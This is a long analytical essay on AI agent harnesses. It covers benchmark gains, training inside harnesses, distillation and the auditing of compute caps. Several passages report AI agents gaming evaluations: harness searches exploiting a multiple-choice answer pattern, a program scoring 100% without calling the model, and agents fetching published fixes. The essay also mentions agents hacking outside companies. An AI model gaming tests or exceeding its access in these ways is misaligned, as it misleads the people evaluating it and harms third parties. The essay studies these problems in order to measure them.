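| Benchmark | MiniMax M2.5 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 40.5% → 61.9% | 23.8% → 38.1% | 42.9% → 57.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 34.8% → 40.9% | 18.2% → 39.4% | 48.5% → 50.0% |
| AppWorld | 45.6% → 55.0% | 20.0% → 44.4% | 41.1% → 77.8% |

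All nine results improved, but by very different amounts. GLM-5 nearly doubled its score on AppWorld, while its gain on SWE-bench Verified amounts to one more pass in 66 attempts. The model never saw the tasks in the second set, but scores on them helped decide which edits to keep. An edit with no real effect can pass by luck, so some of the reported gain may be luck.

In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) used a stronger outside agent instead. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, rewrote harnesses for other models and could read the code, scores and full records of every earlier version. Some of the gains carried over to new material. On nine text-classification datasets that played no part in the search, the new harness averaged 73.1%, against 70.2% for the best hand-built one. On 200 olympiad-level mathematics problems, a harness that looked up similar solved problems raised the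 scores of five models by an average of 4.7 points, though ordinary keyword search already raised them by 3.4. On Terminal-Bench, the new harness scored 76.4% with Opus 4.6, against 74.7% for the better of the two hand-built harnesses the search started from. Lee and colleagues tuned and scored it on the same 89 tasks, however, so this result isn't evidence of a general gain.

An AI company has no stronger agent to improve the harness of its best model, so self-improvement is the more relevant case at the frontier. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) let one fixed model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rewrite both its harness and the strategy it used for rewriting. Average progress across five text-based game environments rose from 18.9% to 33.1% when the model could change only the harness, and to 41.4% when it could also change the strategy. A better harness therefore brought a cheap model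 close to the 42.1% that Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, had scored on the public leaderboard in a different set-up.

The gains had limits. Progress rose from about 3% to 98% on unseen puzzles of one kind, but only from zero to 36% on a harder kind. It barely moved from zero in NetHack, a very long and difficult dungeon game. Zhou concludes that a new harness can't make up for abilities the model lacks, or for a task that gives too little feedback to learn from. The experiment used only one model and a simple starting harness.

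### What can inflate a gain

A weak starting point makes any improvement look large. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) had leading models improve deliberately basic harnesses and scored the results on tasks hidden until the end. It reports each gain as a share of the improvement still possible. On OfficeQA, a set of questions about business documents, the starting harness scored 34.1%. The model that improved it most closed 0.67 of the gap to 100%, which brought the score to about 78% (34.1 + 0.67 × 65.9). The next table converts the best average result for each task set to a final score in the same way and compares it with the best existing harness.

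| Task set | Starting harness | After optimisation | Best existing harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA | 34% | 78% | 73% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research in a fixed collection) | 46% | 76% | 70% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 24% | 45% | 61% |
| GAIA | 0% | 45% | 51% |

Every gain over the starting harness is at least 21 points, though the starting harness for GAIA was a stub that couldn't work. Compared with software that developers could have downloaded, two of the optimised harnesses are 5 or 6 points better and two are worse. Ursekar and colleagues also ran the finished harnesses with two other models per task, and only part of the gain carried over. *Self-Harness* and *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* both began with simple harnesses, so much of their largest gains probably came from catching up with existing software.

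A new harness may also just spend more. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, measured this by giving the old harness the same computing budget as the new one. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote its own harness for CREATE, a test that rewards a large and varied set of good answers, and its score rose by 6.9 points on the test's own scale. The old harness gained 5.1 points when it had the same budget, which leaves

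gain at equal cost = 6.9 − 5.1 = 1.8 points

About three quarters of the improvement therefore came from extra computing and did not require a redesigned harness, though customers may still be happy to pay for that gain.

Tuning to a benchmark is harder to detect. Ding and colleagues studied three methods of automatic improvement on LiveMath, a multiple-choice test of advanced mathematics. In 21 of the 35 tuning questions, one option stated that another answer was correct but that a stronger result could be proven. That option was always right, and all three methods found the pattern. New questions from the same benchmark didn't expose the problem, because many of them had the same flaw. With its new harness, one small model correctly answered all 53 new questions that had such an option, but only 22 of the other 71. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, the search produced a 503-line program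 that scored 100% on the tuning tasks without calling the model.

Across the 21 experiments with a statistically significant gain, Ding and colleagues attribute an average of 54% of the gain to shortcuts like these and 14% to extra computing. At most, about a third could be a general improvement. This doesn't justify discounting every harness gain by two thirds, because many of the experiments used small models and two of the four benchmarks had easy shortcuts. The reviewers found far fewer shortcuts on SWE-bench Verified, but even there, two models with no detected shortcut did worse on new tasks than they had with the old harness.

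Agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, then repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in a typical comparison, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Switching models changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons between harnesses.

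The exceptions depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two harnesses, probably in part because it didn't continue responses that hit a length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks. For some models, costs differed more than scores did. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable improvement for the higher cost.

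Other comparisons suggest that no harness is best for every model. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compares harnesses associated with particular model families with Inspect, a general testing framework, on 570 cases. DeepSeek scored 4.4 points higher in its associated harness than in Inspect, and GLM scored 6.8 points lower, while the results for Claude, GPT and Qwen were unclear. *When Agents Fail* (2026) finds that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) tests 66 combinations of model and harness and finds that the best harness depends on both the model and the task. It used a single run per task and didn't fully match budgets, so some of the differences it found may be due to chance or unequal budgets.

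### A fair test of a new version

To find out whether a new version of Claude Code is better than the current one, Anthropic should run both with the same model, the same outside tools and the same computing budget per task. The tasks should be ones that neither the engineers nor any model used while improving the harness, and some should come from a different benchmark, to catch shortcuts that work only within one benchmark. Running the current version twice would show how much the score varies when the harness doesn't change. Anthropic should also calculate the cost per solved task and make sure the agent can't look up the answers. In Liu and Han's early runs, when agents had web access, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts fetched the published fix.

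Measuring how much a harness adds takes many runs. Liu and Han calculate that a single comparison on 445 tasks detects a 5-point difference about four times in five, while one on 45 tasks detects a 13-point difference only about half the time. Running two versions twice each on 445 tasks takes 1,780 runs to check one modest improvement. A team testing six such changes would need more than ten thousand runs, even if each change was a few lines of text.

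### Strong models and unfamiliar tasks

For a strong model doing ordinary programming, the evidence favours the view that harness work adds little. Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. When they ran the slightly older Opus 5 in a version of Claude Code from a year earlier, it scored within one task of its results in the current version. They also cite a study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues in which 35 successive releases of one harness brought no significant gain for a fixed model, although token use nearly doubled.

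In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found no average gain from automatically improving a harness. They used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini to rewrite a minimal harness on one part of Terminal-Bench, then scored the result on 34 other tasks. The average was 63.2% both before and after. In a separate experiment on the full benchmark, without access to the correct answers, rewriting the harness averaged 67.4%, while making five attempts in the original harness and letting the model pick the best gave 72.3%.

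However, a better harness may have little room to improve scores on these benchmarks. On most of the easier SWE-bench tasks, Opus 5.5 already succeeded 93% to 95% of the time. The tasks also look a lot like the work that companies designed their models and harnesses to do.

Wang and colleagues got very different results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games in which the agent has to discover the rules by playing. They compared a fixed harness with one that the model could rewrite as it played, and allowed the same number of actions in each. The average score rose from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra. The models wrote tools such as one that compared successive images to show what had changed. The starting point was fairly strong, a specialised harness with its memory feature switched off. With memory back on but no other rewriting allowed, Opus scored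 only 59.3.

That is good evidence that a harness can add a lot to a strong model, but not that the gain is general. Wang and colleagues scored each harness on the same game it had adapted to, and a tool for one game may be useless in the next. They also found smaller gains in long simulation games, about 6 points for Opus 4.8 and 4 for GPT-5.4.

People who want to exempt harness work can reasonably cite the programming results as a reason to leave out routine updates to a coding product. Supporters of the whole-system view have a better case when the work is long, unfamiliar and full of feedback. AI research is often like this, since experiments produce scores that an agent can use to revise its methods. A research harness might therefore add more than the bug-fixing benchmarks suggest, but these studies measured benchmark success, not the speed of research.

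If a harness let an agent do the same job with a third of the compute, pass rates would also not reflect that saving, which could matter as much as a higher score under a cap on research compute.

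## Whether harness work ends up in the model

When a company improves a harness, the improvement can carry over to its next model in two ways. The company can train the new model inside the harness, or on records of what an older model did there. It can also use the harness in research that produces better training code and practice tasks for the new model. In both cases, work that changed no weights when it was done helps determine the new model's weights. Anyone who counts only work on the weights as capability research therefore needs to know how much of a harness gain carries over.

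### Training inside a harness

Cursor, which sells a coding agent, describes this kind of training in unusual detail in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The company started with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, trained it further on code, and then used reinforcement learning. Cursor's software gave the model coding problems, with the same tools and structure as a customer's session. The model made several attempts at each problem, each a long series of edits, commands and results. The system scored the attempts for correct, concise and well-engineered code, and the training algorithm adjusted the weights to make the actions in the better attempts more likely.

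The harness affects what the model learns in this process. For example, when a session outgrows the context window, the model has to summarise its own work. Cursor applied the final reward to the summaries as well as the code, so the model learned to write summaries that helped it finish the task. Cursor also penalised faults specific to its product, such as making a to-do list and leaving the items unfinished. To keep the tools realistic, it ran a shadow copy of the product's servers during training. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on Cursor's internal benchmark, against 36.0% for Kimi K2.5, but Cursor doesn't isolate how much of that gain came from training in the product's harness.

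Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, ran a controlled version of the experiment. They used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household jobs such as heating a mug and putting it on a table, with 3,553 tasks for training and 274 for testing. Their sparse harness gave the model one-line descriptions of its tools. A middle version added a list of the tools that would work at each step, and a rich version also explained the tools fully and tracked what the agent was carrying. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, in each harness. (They also tested GPT-5 Mini without training it, and it gained the most from a richer harness.)

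To separate the effect of training from that of the harness, Kim and colleagues trained some models in the sparse harness and gave them a better one only for the test. With one common reinforcement-learning method, Qwen2.5-7B did 20.7 points better if it had trained with the middle harness than if it received that harness afterwards. For the rich harness the gap was 22.5 points. A short period of extra training helped the smaller model catch up, but not completely:

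| When Qwen2.5-3B got the better harness | Success with the middle harness | Success with the rich harness |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the test | 69.3% | 67.6% |
| For extra training, with 20% of the main budget | 71.5% | 75.9% |
| From the start of training | 83.2% | 82.1% |

These are small models in one simulated environment, and the better harnesses included hints from the simulator that a real office or codebase wouldn't supply. But if the result holds for large models, a company has good reason to perfect its harness before training. Suppose Anthropic spends August trying fifty versions of Claude Code's tools on a fixed model, then trains its next model with the best version. A rule that counts only changes to the weights would miss the August work, even though the choice of tools could greatly affect the trained model.

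Training inside a harness can also tie a model to it. When Kim and colleagues renamed the tools and merged 13 of them into 5, a Qwen2.5-7B that had trained in the sparse harness succeeded on 2.7% of tasks, compared with 13.5% without any extra training. Training in the rich harness made models much more robust to the change. Training with a variety of harnesses may not solve the problem, though. In a coding study by Le and colleagues, cited in *Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026), training with feedback from several harnesses did not improve transfer to a simple harness that the model hadn't seen. Some of what training adds to the weights is therefore skill at using a particular harness.

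### Products and models that companies develop together

OpenAI appears to train its coding models much as Cursor does. Willison (2026), in *How I think about Codex*, quotes Gabriel Chua, an OpenAI engineer, who writes that "Codex models are trained in the presence of the harness". Chua says that tool use, execution loops, summarising old material and repeated checking are part of how the model learns to operate. He adds that OpenAI shapes the harness around how the model plans and recovers from failure, so the model and the harness influence each other.

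OpenAI's product documents give smaller examples. The *o3 o4 mini Codex system card addendum* says that OpenAI trained the first Codex model to cite terminal logs and files so that users could check its work. *Introducing upgrades to Codex* says that the company trained GPT-5-Codex specifically for code review, a feature of the product. Michael Bolin, who leads the open-source part of Codex, told Turing Post that the model would dominate the experience but that the harness still left a lot of room for innovation. He described engineers and researchers "co-developing the agent together".

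Anthropic's public account is less detailed. Cloud Native Now's *How Anthropic Dogfoods On Claude Code* quotes the company as saying that its staff use Claude Code with the latest research versions of its models, which gives them direct feedback on how the models' behaviour is changing. This shows that the product helps guide model development, but not that Anthropic trains Claude inside Claude Code.

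Academic researchers have gone further and combined both kinds of improvement in a single run. In *CoHARL*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained one model across a population of harnesses while another component read the records and rewrote the harness code. The resulting system solved 27.6% of the software bugs in SWE-rebench, 6.4 percentage points more than searching for a harness alone. With equal training budgets, it also did better than finding a good harness first and then training the model in it.

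Researchers improve the harness and the model together because a change to one alters the value of changes to the other. *Co-Harness* (2026) describes a cycle in which a better harness produces cleaner records for training a stronger model, which then exposes problems in the harness that nobody could see before. *VACE* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to answer after looking up one document, which may suit an early version of a model but, if left unchanged, will make a better-trained version stop before it has enough evidence.

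A combined run is easy to classify because it changes the weights, so even the narrowest definition of frontier research can count all of it. That definition would exclude the same harness work if it had been done three months earlier on a fixed model.

### Harness distillation

In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, the harness stayed in place after training. In harness distillation, the developer trains a model on what it does inside a harness, with the aim that it will perform as well without one.

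Zhao, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Training with Harnesses*, tested a method in which a model learns from a better-equipped copy of itself. For each training question, Qwen3-8B first writes an answer with no help. The same model also works through the question in a harness, which produces useful notes, such as a plan or a set of similar cases. A frozen copy of the original model then reads the notes and goes through the unaided answer one token at a time, calculating how likely each possible next token would be. Training moves the unaided model's probabilities towards those of the copy that has the notes:

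loss = average over tokens of D(p(next token | question, notes, answer so far) ‖ q(next token | question, answer so far))

Here p gives the frozen copy's probabilities, q gives those of the model in training, and D measures how far apart they are. The loss is zero when the model in training makes the same predictions without the notes as the frozen copy makes with them.

For classification, the harness found similar cases with known answers, had the model draft an answer, and then showed it cases that supported or contradicted the draft. The table gives scores on two tests, predicting criminal charges and identifying types of chemical reaction, before and after training.

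| Test | Original model alone | Original model in the harness | Trained model alone | Trained model in the harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges | 55.3 | 60.2 | 69.5 | 68.4 |
| Chemical reactions | 30.1 | 79.0 | 90.8 | 83.6 |

After training, putting the model back in the harness made it slightly worse at law and clearly worse at chemistry. For mathematics, Zhao and colleagues used a harness that made a plan before solving each problem. With eight attempts per problem, the trained model solved 69.5% of competition problems at least once without the harness and 69.1% with it, so the harness no longer helped in mathematics either.

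The table overstates the benefit of distillation, because ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions also helped a lot. It reached 62.4 on criminal charges and 90.0 on chemical reactions with no harness. Distillation therefore added only about 7 points in law and less than 1 in chemistry over ordinary reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues also report each method's best score during training, which makes all the methods look better.

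There is better evidence that a *procedure* passed into the weights. The share of sampled legal answers that cited a specific past case rose from 7.5% early in training to 97.5% late in training, even though the model no longer received any cases. It had learned the habit of reasoning from precedents, but not necessarily the precedents themselves, so it may have cited cases that don't exist.

*Harness-Zero* extends distillation to agents with tools. Ye and colleagues had a model develop specialised harnesses for spreadsheets, everyday apps and chemistry. They then ran Qwen3.5-9B in a bare harness with only the command line. Before each action, GPT-5.6 Sol consulted guidance from the specialised harness and either approved the action or replaced it with one that the small model could have taken. Finally, they fine-tuned the small model on the corrected records.

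Training raised the model's average success with only the command line from 23.3% to 44.3%. The untrained model had reached 41.7% with the specialised harnesses attached. The trained model also read 27% to 87% fewer tokens per task, because it no longer needed long instructions. It did better than the untrained model with harnesses on spreadsheets and apps but worse on chemistry (30% against 38%), where the harness had supplied specialist knowledge and a program for checking molecules.

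A control experiment on the chemistry task suggests that the small model's improvement depended on the harness's guidance, not only on corrections from GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model. When GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the actions without that guidance, the trained model scored 11%, about the same as with no training. Training the small model to copy GPT-5.6 Sol's own work in the specialised harness produced a lower score, 3%, because the small model kept calling tools it no longer had.

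Ye and colleagues expect a cycle in which better models build better harnesses and the gains are then trained into the models' weights. They tested only one round, using stronger models to build the harness and do the reviewing. A company can't do this for its best model because it has no stronger one. Leading models benefited from reviewing their own actions with the harness's guidance, but the experiment didn't train them on the results.

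### What stays outside the weights

Training can't absorb everything a harness does. Zhao and colleagues point out that a model may learn when to search the web or run a program, but it can't learn the results in advance. In the auth.ts job, training could teach Claude to run the tests before editing, but it couldn't teach Claude which tests will fail in a file it has never seen.

Long searches are harder to train into a model. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) tested a harness that had Qwen3-1.7B write several solutions to a mathematics problem and then combine them in stages. With 85 calls to the model, the harness got 43.6% of the problems right. A model of the same size, trained on records of the whole process and answering in one pass, levelled off at about 36%. Fine-tuning more of its parameters added only 2.2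 points, but a 4-billion-parameter model trained on the records closed the gap.

They also give a mathematical reason to expect such a gap. On a map of one-way streets, it's easy to check whether one street connects two corners, but finding out whether a route connects two distant corners can take many steps. A harness can query the model about one street at a time and keep a list of the corners it has reached. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, a model with a fixed number of layers that writes only a short chain of reasoning can't solve the route problem for every map on its own. A larger model can handle larger maps, and a longer chain of reasoning lets the model do more of the search itself.

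So a company probably can't train a big search into the same model that carried it out. But its next model will often be larger or reason for longer, and those changes closed the gap in these experiments. The limit looks to me more like a delay than a permanent barrier.

Distillation is awkward for a rule that covers only changes to a model's weights, because the training step can be so small. Ye and colleagues used 1,269 corrected records, which is a negligible amount of training compared with the 10²⁶-operation threshold in the Californian and New York laws. The rule would technically count that step but miss most of the work that made it useful. Even the European Commission's broader count would apparently leave out the trials from which engineers learned which harness to build.

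### Harnesses as research labour

A harness can also advance the next model by helping people and agents do the research, even if it leaves no trace in the model's training data. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that included staff from leading AI companies. One company employee had used internal AI tools to make about a thousand reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks for training future models. He could have made far fewer by himself. If a better harness lets an agent build such environments more reliably, the next model benefits even if nobody trains it in that harness.

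Toner and colleagues define AI research and development as work that improves the capabilities of AI systems, and explicitly include "creating new tools for AI models to use". Much harness work qualifies under their definition, whether or not it helps the next model. The size of the research route still matters for a cap or a lag because it determines how much a company could gain by moving people onto research harnesses.

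Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) provide the most direct measurements in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*. They used MLE-bench, a collection of past machine-learning competitions in which agents build models and earn medals by matching good human entries. Each agent had one graphics chip and up to 24 hours. They kept the underlying model fixed, started with a plain chat interface, and added the features of modern research harnesses a few at a time.

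The largest improvement came from letting the model read and write files and run commands. Once it could do this, the way the search for solutions was organised made no significant difference. Teams of agents did not help either. On a set of 14 competitions, a single long session won medals 55.7% of the time, compared with 45.2% when helper agents were added and 33.3% for three parallel sessions that could message one another.

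Brilliantov and colleagues then compared the single session, which they call Malena, with four published research harnesses. With the GLM 5.2 model, Malena won medals in 62.5% of competitions, against 47.1% for the best of the four. No published harness did significantly better than Malena with any of the leading models they tested. A smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, did better on average in an elaborate harness called MLEvolve than in Malena, though the uncertainty ranges for the two medal rates overlapped.

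Malena is still a harness, with file access, a command line, tools for managing background jobs and a prompt that tells the model to keep going. The measurements show that these basics matter a lot and that more machinery adds little for a strong model. However, the measurements don't cover every kind of saving. Malena's model use cost about $12 per run with GLM 5.2, compared with about $2 for a harness called AiScientist, although renting the graphics chip cost more than either.

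As an explanation, Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that post-training for coding agents has replaced the structure that researchers used to build by hand. Their records of the runs fit this idea. Without being told to, the strong models tried unusual techniques, reused earlier code and concentrated on combining their best solutions near the end. The Gemma result fits too, since a weaker agent would need more help.

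But they didn't train one model with this kind of post-training and an otherwise identical one without it. The strong and weak models differ in other ways, including size. Longer context windows could also explain why elaborate memory systems have become redundant, and some of the competition solutions may have been in the models' training data. The post-training hypothesis is plausible, but the experiment shows only that the extra machinery no longer helps on these tasks.

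For pacing, this is some reassurance that a clever research harness would not cancel out a cap on computing. But competitions that fit on one chip are very different from designing a frontier training run. Brilliantov and colleagues also tried 40 open scientific research tasks, on which Malena and AiScientist performed about equally well with the strongest model.

### Why absorption cuts both ways

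If training keeps absorbing what harnesses do, current harness work will matter less to future agents. Developers already see signs of this. InfoQ's *Code with Claude* (2026) reports that smarter models let Vercel simplify the harness of v0, its tool for building websites. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said that his engineers now work more on approvals and security guardrails. Training can't easily replace those parts, because a permission check has to work even when the model makes a mistake. If this trend continues, a cap that exempted harness work would exempt a shrinking source of capability and many of the safeguards.

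But the gains may shrink because the harness has become part of training. OpenAI and Cursor train models to use their products' tools, loops and summaries, so later models will need less help with them. The engineers who designed those features contributed to the model, even if a test eventually shows that the model works without them.

This makes some of the evidence against counting harness work harder to interpret. Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5 did about as well in a year-old version of Claude Code as in the current one. A year of harness work may have achieved little, or some of that work may already have influenced the model through training, so that the model kept the benefits of newer harnesses even when it ran in the old one.

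Suppose a new harness raises a fixed model's score from 50% to 60%. The company trains its next model in that harness, and the new model scores 75% with it and 74% without it. Testing the new model both ways would show a one-point gain from the harness. To measure how much training in the harness improved the model itself, the company would have to repeat the training without it. Kim and colleagues could make such comparisons because their models were small, and their main experiments still took about 1,800 GPU-hours. A company is unlikely to repeat a frontier training run only to decide whether its harness work counts as capability research.

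Some harnesses may not feed the next model in this way. The elaborate search programs that lost to Malena may have contributed nothing to the training of GLM 5.2, whose developers could have taught it to work independently with a simple command-line loop. A bank's approval rules may never be used in a training run. But the companies' own accounts of Codex and Cursor show that their harness work contributes to models as well as products. A rule that counts work contributing to the next model should therefore cover improvements to the tools and loops those companies train with, even when the engineers who make them never work on the model's weights.

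## Whether an outsider could tell product work from research

If a rule counts harness work when it contributes to the next model, someone outside the company has to determine which work does. The company has an interest in the answer, because under a 15% cap every project that passes as product work leaves more computing power for training.

### One change, several uses

Suppose an engineer at Anthropic changes how Claude Code shortens test output and tries the new version on 2,000 programming tasks. Customers and the company's researchers get the change in the same August update. In November, another team copies the code into the software that trains the next model. An auditor who read the code in August would find no sign in it that it would later be used for training.

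The staff and the test runs are just as hard to classify. OpenAI's engineers and researchers develop Codex together, so job titles don't separate product work from research. Each test run produces a transcript and a score. A product manager can use them to decide whether to release the new version, and a researcher can later select the best transcripts as training data.

An engineer could tell an auditor what a change was for, but even an honest answer would be weak evidence. She may have meant only to help customers, without knowing how another team will use the change later. She may also have had both uses in mind, so that calling it product work would be true but incomplete. And once there is a cap on research, everyone who writes a project description knows that calling the work research will use up part of the company's allowance.

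The AI Futures Project expects regulators to have similar trouble separating safety research from capability research. Companies know more about their work than regulators do, and there is also "real ambiguity", since most projects will probably be a mixture of the two. Giving auditors more access helps with the information gap but not with the ambiguity.

How a company uses a finished harness is better evidence than anyone's intentions. An auditor can check whether researchers' accounts use it, whether training jobs include its code and whether its transcripts end up in a dataset. But this evidence may arrive months after the company has used the computing power.

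### What the audit would record

According to Lifland, an auditor has to check that the company uses its disclosed computing as claimed, and that it isn't hiding other computing. Hidden chips are a problem for any rule about computing, but harness work is hard to audit mostly because of the first check.

Dean and Larsen propose an audit that starts from a log of every job. Each entry lists the GPU-hours, chip type and time window, along with details that depend on the kind of job.

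| Kind of job | Who ran it | Other details in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner | Code and datasets; the agent that started the job; any jobs and agents the job started |
| Customer use | Access key or account | Model; amount of text; transcript, unless the customer has zero data retention; whether the result feeds into training |
| Internal use of a model | Access key | The same details as for customer use; any AI research jobs launched |
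| Monitoring | Owner | Model; amount of text; transcript, unless the monitored text is under zero data retention; the jobs it monitors |

The links between jobs are especially useful for harness work. If an agent in a new harness launches a training experiment, the log links the harness to the experiment. An auditor could also search the code of later training jobs for parts of the harness. But the log can't track ideas that people carry from harness work into training. If an engineer learns from 2,000 test runs that shorter output works better, and a colleague applies that in new training code written from scratch, no entry connects the runs to the training.

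Even a complete entry can be ambiguous. One of Dean and Larsen's invented entries describes a research job that runs an evaluation script on a set of reinforcement-learning environments. The job could be a safety test, a harness test or preparation for training.

### Sorting the jobs

People and AI classifiers would share the sorting. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation after OpenAI's agents hacked into outside companies in July. METR had about 1,300 transcripts to investigate, many of them millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million file fragments. It handed much of the reading to AI, at a cost of roughly $400,000, and OpenAI had to raise its usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. METR was still unsure whether the AI's findings were true.

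That works out at about $300 per transcript. At the same rate, reading ten thousand harness tests would cost about $3 million, while running them would cost only $60,000, at 2 GPU-hours each and an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. The comparison overstates the cost of an audit, because METR was looking for misconduct in unusually long records and an auditor could classify most jobs from the code and a few transcripts. Still, it suggests that nobody will read every transcript. The doubts about reliability also apply here, since an AI classifier would have to infer a job's purpose from records that may not show it.

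AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a way to reduce how much inspectors would have to read. They would pick out the jobs that use the most computing power and check whether those are capability research. This would catch an automated search that tests a harness a million times, but it could miss a research harness developed in small batches.

### Thirty projects in public

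As a further check, Dean and Larsen propose that each report include public descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as non-capabilities work. The company would choose the projects at random, with larger ones more likely to be picked.

Take the company from the earlier examples, which uses 10 million GPU-hours in two weeks, and suppose 11% of that, or 1.1 million, goes to research outside the capabilities category. If the 30 projects come from that research, and 20,000 GPU-hours of harness tests are among it, the tests make up 1.8% of the pool. The chance that at least one of the 30 draws picks them is

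1 − (1 − 0.018)³⁰ ≈ 42%

If the team did the same amount of testing every two weeks, the chance of being picked at least once in five reports would be about 94%. A block of 200,000 GPU-hours would almost certainly appear in the first report.

Sampling is therefore a good way to reveal projects, but readers' ability to judge them depends on the descriptions. "Improving how our coding agent handles test output" accurately describes the change to Claude Code and makes it sound like product work. The description would be much more useful if it had to state which internal teams use the result and whether any training job includes the code.

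### The outside auditor

A third party would then verify the report. Dean and Larsen also want the report to list possible mistakes and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and to estimate the error rate. They suggest that companies first publish the reports in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later through a channel with heavier penalties for false statements, such as financial disclosures. They expect this to prompt a lot of internal checking, because the chief executive and the board will want to be sure they aren't lying.

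The AI Futures Project's list of possible auditors includes a government agency, representatives of rival companies, and private firms that the government certifies, much as it approves the societies that inspect ships. Rivals would probably understand a harness best, but they would also have the most to gain from seeing it. AI auditors have an advantage here because a company can wipe their memory after the inspection.

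Access probably matters more than the type of auditor. An auditor who only receives answers to a list of questions has to rely on the company's description of a harness project. One with an employee's access to the company's systems could open the training software in November and look for the August code. The AI Futures Project would go further and embed auditors in the company, where they could also question the engineers.

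### What an error of 6% would mean

Dean and Larsen think the basic audit isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then be under strong pressure to get around the audit. They estimate that further measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure, but they say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

The consequences depend on what the 6% is a share of. If it is 6% of the company's total computing, a company that reported 15% for capability research could be using 21%. In Gan's model, where the pace of research rises with the square root of computing, research would then go about 18% faster than the cap was meant to allow. The unreported 600,000 GPU-hours would be enough for thirty projects the size of the harness tests. If it is 6% of the capability research figure, the true share would be just under 16%, and research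 would go only about 3% faster.

An error rate is also only meaningful if there is a right answer. Two careful auditors could agree on every fact about a harness and still disagree about whether a general coding agent is a narrow product, and better logs wouldn't resolve that disagreement. Uncertainty about the definition therefore adds to the 6%, unless Dean and Larsen's further measures somehow settle the definition.

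Dean and Larsen worry most about two risks, misclassified research and work done on computing outside the company. Both can happen without anyone deciding to deceive. When teams compete for a limited allowance, each will tend to describe its work in whatever way counts least against that allowance. Each description may be defensible while the reported total gradually diverges from what the company is doing. Dean and Larsen recommend that the reports state that the company isn't doing either, which would at least make somebody responsible for the total.

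### A standard list of research tasks

If stated purposes are unreliable, auditors could classify the tasks people and agents carry out. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is a first attempt at the list of tasks they would need. O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 American jobs and the tasks in each. Its entry for computer research scientists is too vague for this purpose. The first task listed is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software".

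Epoch AI's version has more than sixty tasks in six categories, which follow the stages of research at a frontier company. It rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. One category, "Run", covers training runs and the public deployment of systems. Its three parts are monitoring runs, keeping the hardware healthy, and keeping the service stable for customers.

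Harness work would appear on such a list, though probably under another name. Epoch AI mentions scaffolds among the things a team needs before it can run a benchmark, so somebody has to build them first. Testing a harness means running evaluations and watching for failures, which fits the "Run" category.

But being on the list doesn't make a task capability research. The list includes keeping the service that customers use stable, and Dean and Larsen count computing used to serve customers separately from capabilities. Epoch AI designed the list to track how much of AI research AI can do, so it makes sense for it to include everything a frontier company's researchers and engineers depend on. A regulator who used the list to define capability research would also cover a good deal of ordinary operations work.

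The list would be more useful as a shared vocabulary. Epoch AI suggests classifying companies' internal AI usage logs by task, with labels such as "writing experiment code" or "deciding what experiment to run next". Those labels describe what happened in a session, so two auditors are more likely to agree on them than on the session's purpose. Auditors could see from the labels that an agent spent a week analysing failed runs and editing tool descriptions, but someone would still have to decide whether that week counts towards the cap when customers and researchers both use the harness.

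Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective and expects the list to need corrections. It also warns that future AI systems may make progress in ways that look nothing like current research, which a list based on human work would miss.

### The Frascati test

Statisticians have had to separate research from ordinary software development for decades. The OECD's Frascati Manual, whose current edition dates from 2015, sets out how countries should measure spending on research and development. It counts a software project only if the project depends on a scientific or technological advance for its completion and aims to systematically resolve a scientific or technological uncertainty. Routine debugging and new features built with existing tools normally don't qualify. An upgrade to an existing program can qualify if it advances knowledge.

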